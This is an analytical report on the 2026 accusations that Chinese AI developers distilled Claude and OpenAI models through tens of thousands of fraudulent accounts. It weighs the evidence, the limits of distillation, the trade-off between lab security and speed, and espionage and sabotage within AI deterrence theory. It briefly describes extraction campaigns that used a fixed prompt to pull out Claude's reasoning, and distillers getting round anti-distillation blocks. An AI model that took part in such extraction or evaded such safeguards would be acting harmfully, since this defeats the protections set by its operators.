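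Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese developers used resellers to get access. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Claude with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Distillation lets a rival obtain an advance almost immediately. While MiniMax, another Chinese developer, was copying an older Anthropic model, Anthropic released a new one, and MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But a rival can't distil a model until the laboratory lets customers use it, and an insider could get access to it months earlier.

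### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI complained to the House committee on competition with China about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

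In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar accusation in a memo (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In June Anthropic told senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026).

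Anthropic's September figures were much larger. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the figures cover different periods, so the last column here converts them to daily averages.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
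| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The shorter periods may be bursts, so DeepSeek need not have kept up that rate for long. The new Alibaba figures are also hard to reconcile with June's. The total is five times as large, but Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) puts the number of fraudulent accounts at just over 3,500. Anthropic may have been describing two different campaigns. It attributed the later traffic to a single effort because all the accounts used the same fixed prompt to extract Claude's reasoning. It also said that Moonshot had secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model.

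The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and listed the American models they said each had copied. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), the agencies wrote that the copying had happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". They did not claim that Beijing had ordered it. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

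The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training costs because it left out the cost of data obtained through distillation. The figure covered only the final training run of one model, and DeepSeek had said at the time that it excluded earlier research and experiments.

### The evidence and the replies

Anthropic based its February attributions on internet addresses, account records and shared payment methods, and in some cases on matching observations by other companies. It said it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched the records of other accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. If true, this is strong evidence of who sent the requests. But Anthropic has kept the records private, and it competes with the companies it accuses. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai notes that Anthropic used the same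 announcement to argue for American chip controls.

According to Caixin Global (2026), the agencies said that Moonshot had extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives K3's release date as 16 July. By then, however, customers had been able to use Fable 5 for only about 18 days because of the June export order. That may have been enough for a last round of training on Claude's answers, but Moonshot must have built most of K3 earlier.

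The publicly checkable evidence comes from Chinese researchers themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that the practice had spread from university experiments into industry. Some authors named the American model they had used, which suggests that they weren't ashamed of it. The documents don't show whether their employers also used fake accounts.

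Chinese officials have consistently rejected the accusations. PC Gamer quotes the embassy in Washington calling the April memo "pure slander", and the commerce ministry described the September claims as "groundless and legally unsound". None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. Privately, at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, a US official told Reuters. They promised nothing specific. By September, China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

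Some American companies also objected. On 24 July Jensen Huang of Nvidia published a letter urging officials not to confuse an essential technique with unauthorised data collection. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed it. Nvidia has an interest in selling chips to the accused. Critics have also pointed to the American laboratories' own use of other people's work. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over books it had used.

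It is unclear which law distillation breaks. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models, but breaching a contract is different from stealing a trade secret, and a company that sells answers can hardly claim they are secret. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. According to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, current export controls don't cover distillation either. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported in November that US officials had threatened sanctions but had not yet punished any Chinese AI company.

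### What distillation cannot deliver

Distillation does not give a developer the teacher model's weights or the methods that produced them. As Reuters notes, it also cannot reproduce everything the teacher can do, because the student model learns mainly from the examples it sees. The developer still needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it.

Even the largest alleged campaign involved far less data than developers use to train a new model. If each of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba contained 2,000 tokens (an average assumed for illustration), the total would be about 300 billion tokens, or around 2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. But a relatively small set of good examples can still make a large difference. In January 2025, DeepSeek greatly improved several small models from other developers by training them on about 800,000 examples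 produced with its own R1 model.

Distillers can also lose their supply of data. Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as companies get better at detecting distillation. In October Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, while blocking fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. These are the company's own early results, and distillers have got round its blocks before. The Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers warned that developers who rely on distillation may, over time, come to depend on other people's breakthroughs.

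Anthropic and Reuters disagree about what distillation means for chip controls. Reuters suggests that it could undercut them, since it lets Chinese developers build useful models with less computing. Anthropic says it strengthens the case for them, because distilling on a large scale also takes chips. They could both be right, since training a model on another model's answers takes fewer chips than building one from scratch, but a developer with ten times as many chips can make much better use of the same answers.

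### How much of China's progress is copied

The three American agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies develop models. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, writes in Just Security that theft through distillation is "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress. None of them has published a calculation of how much distillation contributed.

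Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the American frontier since 2023. Mahmood argues that copying would naturally produce such a steady lag, while independent research would be very unlikely to. But the lag could have other causes. Chinese researchers read the same papers as everyone else, and they can learn from each new American model which goals are worth pursuing. They also work with fewer and older chips, which could keep them a fairly constant distance behind. Mahmood concedes that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

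He is less careful about espionage. He told the committee that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had prompted Ding's thefts, but the judge later found nothing in the trial evidence linking Ding's Chinese colleagues to the government. No public evidence shows that any leading Chinese model depends on weights or training methods taken from an American laboratory. A secret theft might leave no public evidence, but developers who already had a model's weights would have little reason to run thousands of fake accounts to collect its answers. The scale of the distillation campaigns is therefore weak evidence that the companies running them didn't have the newest Claude models' weights. It is much weaker evidence that they didn't have training recipes, because a developer could use those together with distilled data.

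China's own research clearly accounts for part of its progress in AI. By 2025, more authors at the leading machine-learning conference were based in China than in the United States. American companies have also built on Chinese work. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, based its Composer 2 model on a version of the Chinese model Kimi.

Next year's models may not show whether distillation is the main cause. If it is, Anthropic's safeguards should widen the gap, but Washington tightened chip controls a few weeks after those safeguards took effect, so a wider gap in 2027 could be due to either.

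### Securing, slowing down or running faster

Aschenbrenner concluded from the risk of theft that laboratories should tighten security and then stay ahead. In the seven-month example, suppose that strict security delays the leader by two months but keeps both weights and recipes safe until the rival catches up on its own. The lead falls to five months, which is far better than the 1.5 months left after an early theft of weights. The laboratory would do better without security only if it delayed the work by more than 5.5 months. But if security protects only the weights, and a researcher passes on the recipe on the first day of training, a well-equipped rival is still just a month behind.

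Will DePue favors going faster and thinks AI leaders can't sacrifice speed for security. If a rival can steal each model within 1.5 months, extending *L* from seven months to ten doesn't lengthen the lead. But if the leader's models improve twice as fast, a rival 1.5 months behind is twice as far behind in ability, which may be what matters to an army or a customer. Anyone who wants time to test a dangerous model before a rival has an equal one still gets only 1.5 months.

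One argument for slowing down is that if a laboratory can't keep its lead, much of what it spends on extending that lead benefits its rival, so moving carefully may be safer. Whether a country could slow down alone depends on how much of its rival's progress comes from copying. A rival that relies on copying would soon run short of new things to copy and slow down too, but one with strong research of its own would overtake. American officials who call distillation the core of Chinese AI therefore make it sound safer for the United States to slow down alone, probably without meaning to. If Chinese developers do have strong research of their own, as people close to them say, a slowdown would need an agreement with Beijing.

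### Spying as reassurance

Foreign spying can reassure a rival that fears the worst, though most of this report treats it as a loss. In 1961, American satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than Washington had feared. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the two governments promised not to interfere with each other's means of checking compliance, including satellites. Human spies have also provided reassurance. Rainer Rupp, an East German agent at NATO headquarters, said that during a nuclear exercise in November 1983 he had reported that NATO was not preparing to attack.

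Applied to AI, the argument is that a government that can't see into a rival's laboratories may assume the rival is close to a decisive advantage, and may race or attack as a result. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) builds a theory of deterrence on a related idea. It was written by Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project by hacking it or even striking its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

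A state has to know about a rival's AI project before it can decide whether to sabotage it, so espionage comes first. The threat of sabotage works as a deterrent only if each side expects the other to notice a bid for dominance. Spying can also prevent sabotage by showing that a feared project is ordinary or going badly.

Whether successful espionage would prevent an attack or provoke one depends on what the government already believes. Suppose it would attack a rival's project if it thought there was more than a 20% chance that the project was about to give the rival a decisive advantage. Without spies it puts the chance at 25%, so it attacks, and if that estimate is accurate, three out of four such attacks hit a harmless project. A reliable spy would prevent those three. If the government had instead put the chance at 10%, it would have left the project alone, and the same spy would lead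 it to attack in one case out of ten.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in a 2025 essay, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, that AI progress is too hard to see for this kind of deterrence to be reliable. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but a better training method may change nothing visible from outside. Spies can also misread what they see. In 1981 the KGB began asking its officers abroad to look for signs of a coming nuclear attack, including lights on late in government buildings. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who worked for Britain, the officers reported such signs even when they did not believe an attack was coming, which added to the alarm in Moscow.

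Spying on a laboratory also differs from satellite surveillance in what the observer gains. A photograph of a missile silo doesn't enable anyone to build the missile, but a spy who reads enough of a laboratory's documents to judge its progress may be able to copy its methods. He may also be able to damage the training run. A laboratory that discovers him can't tell whether his government wanted reassurance, a copy or a way to sabotage the model, and it would be reckless to assume that reassurance was the aim.
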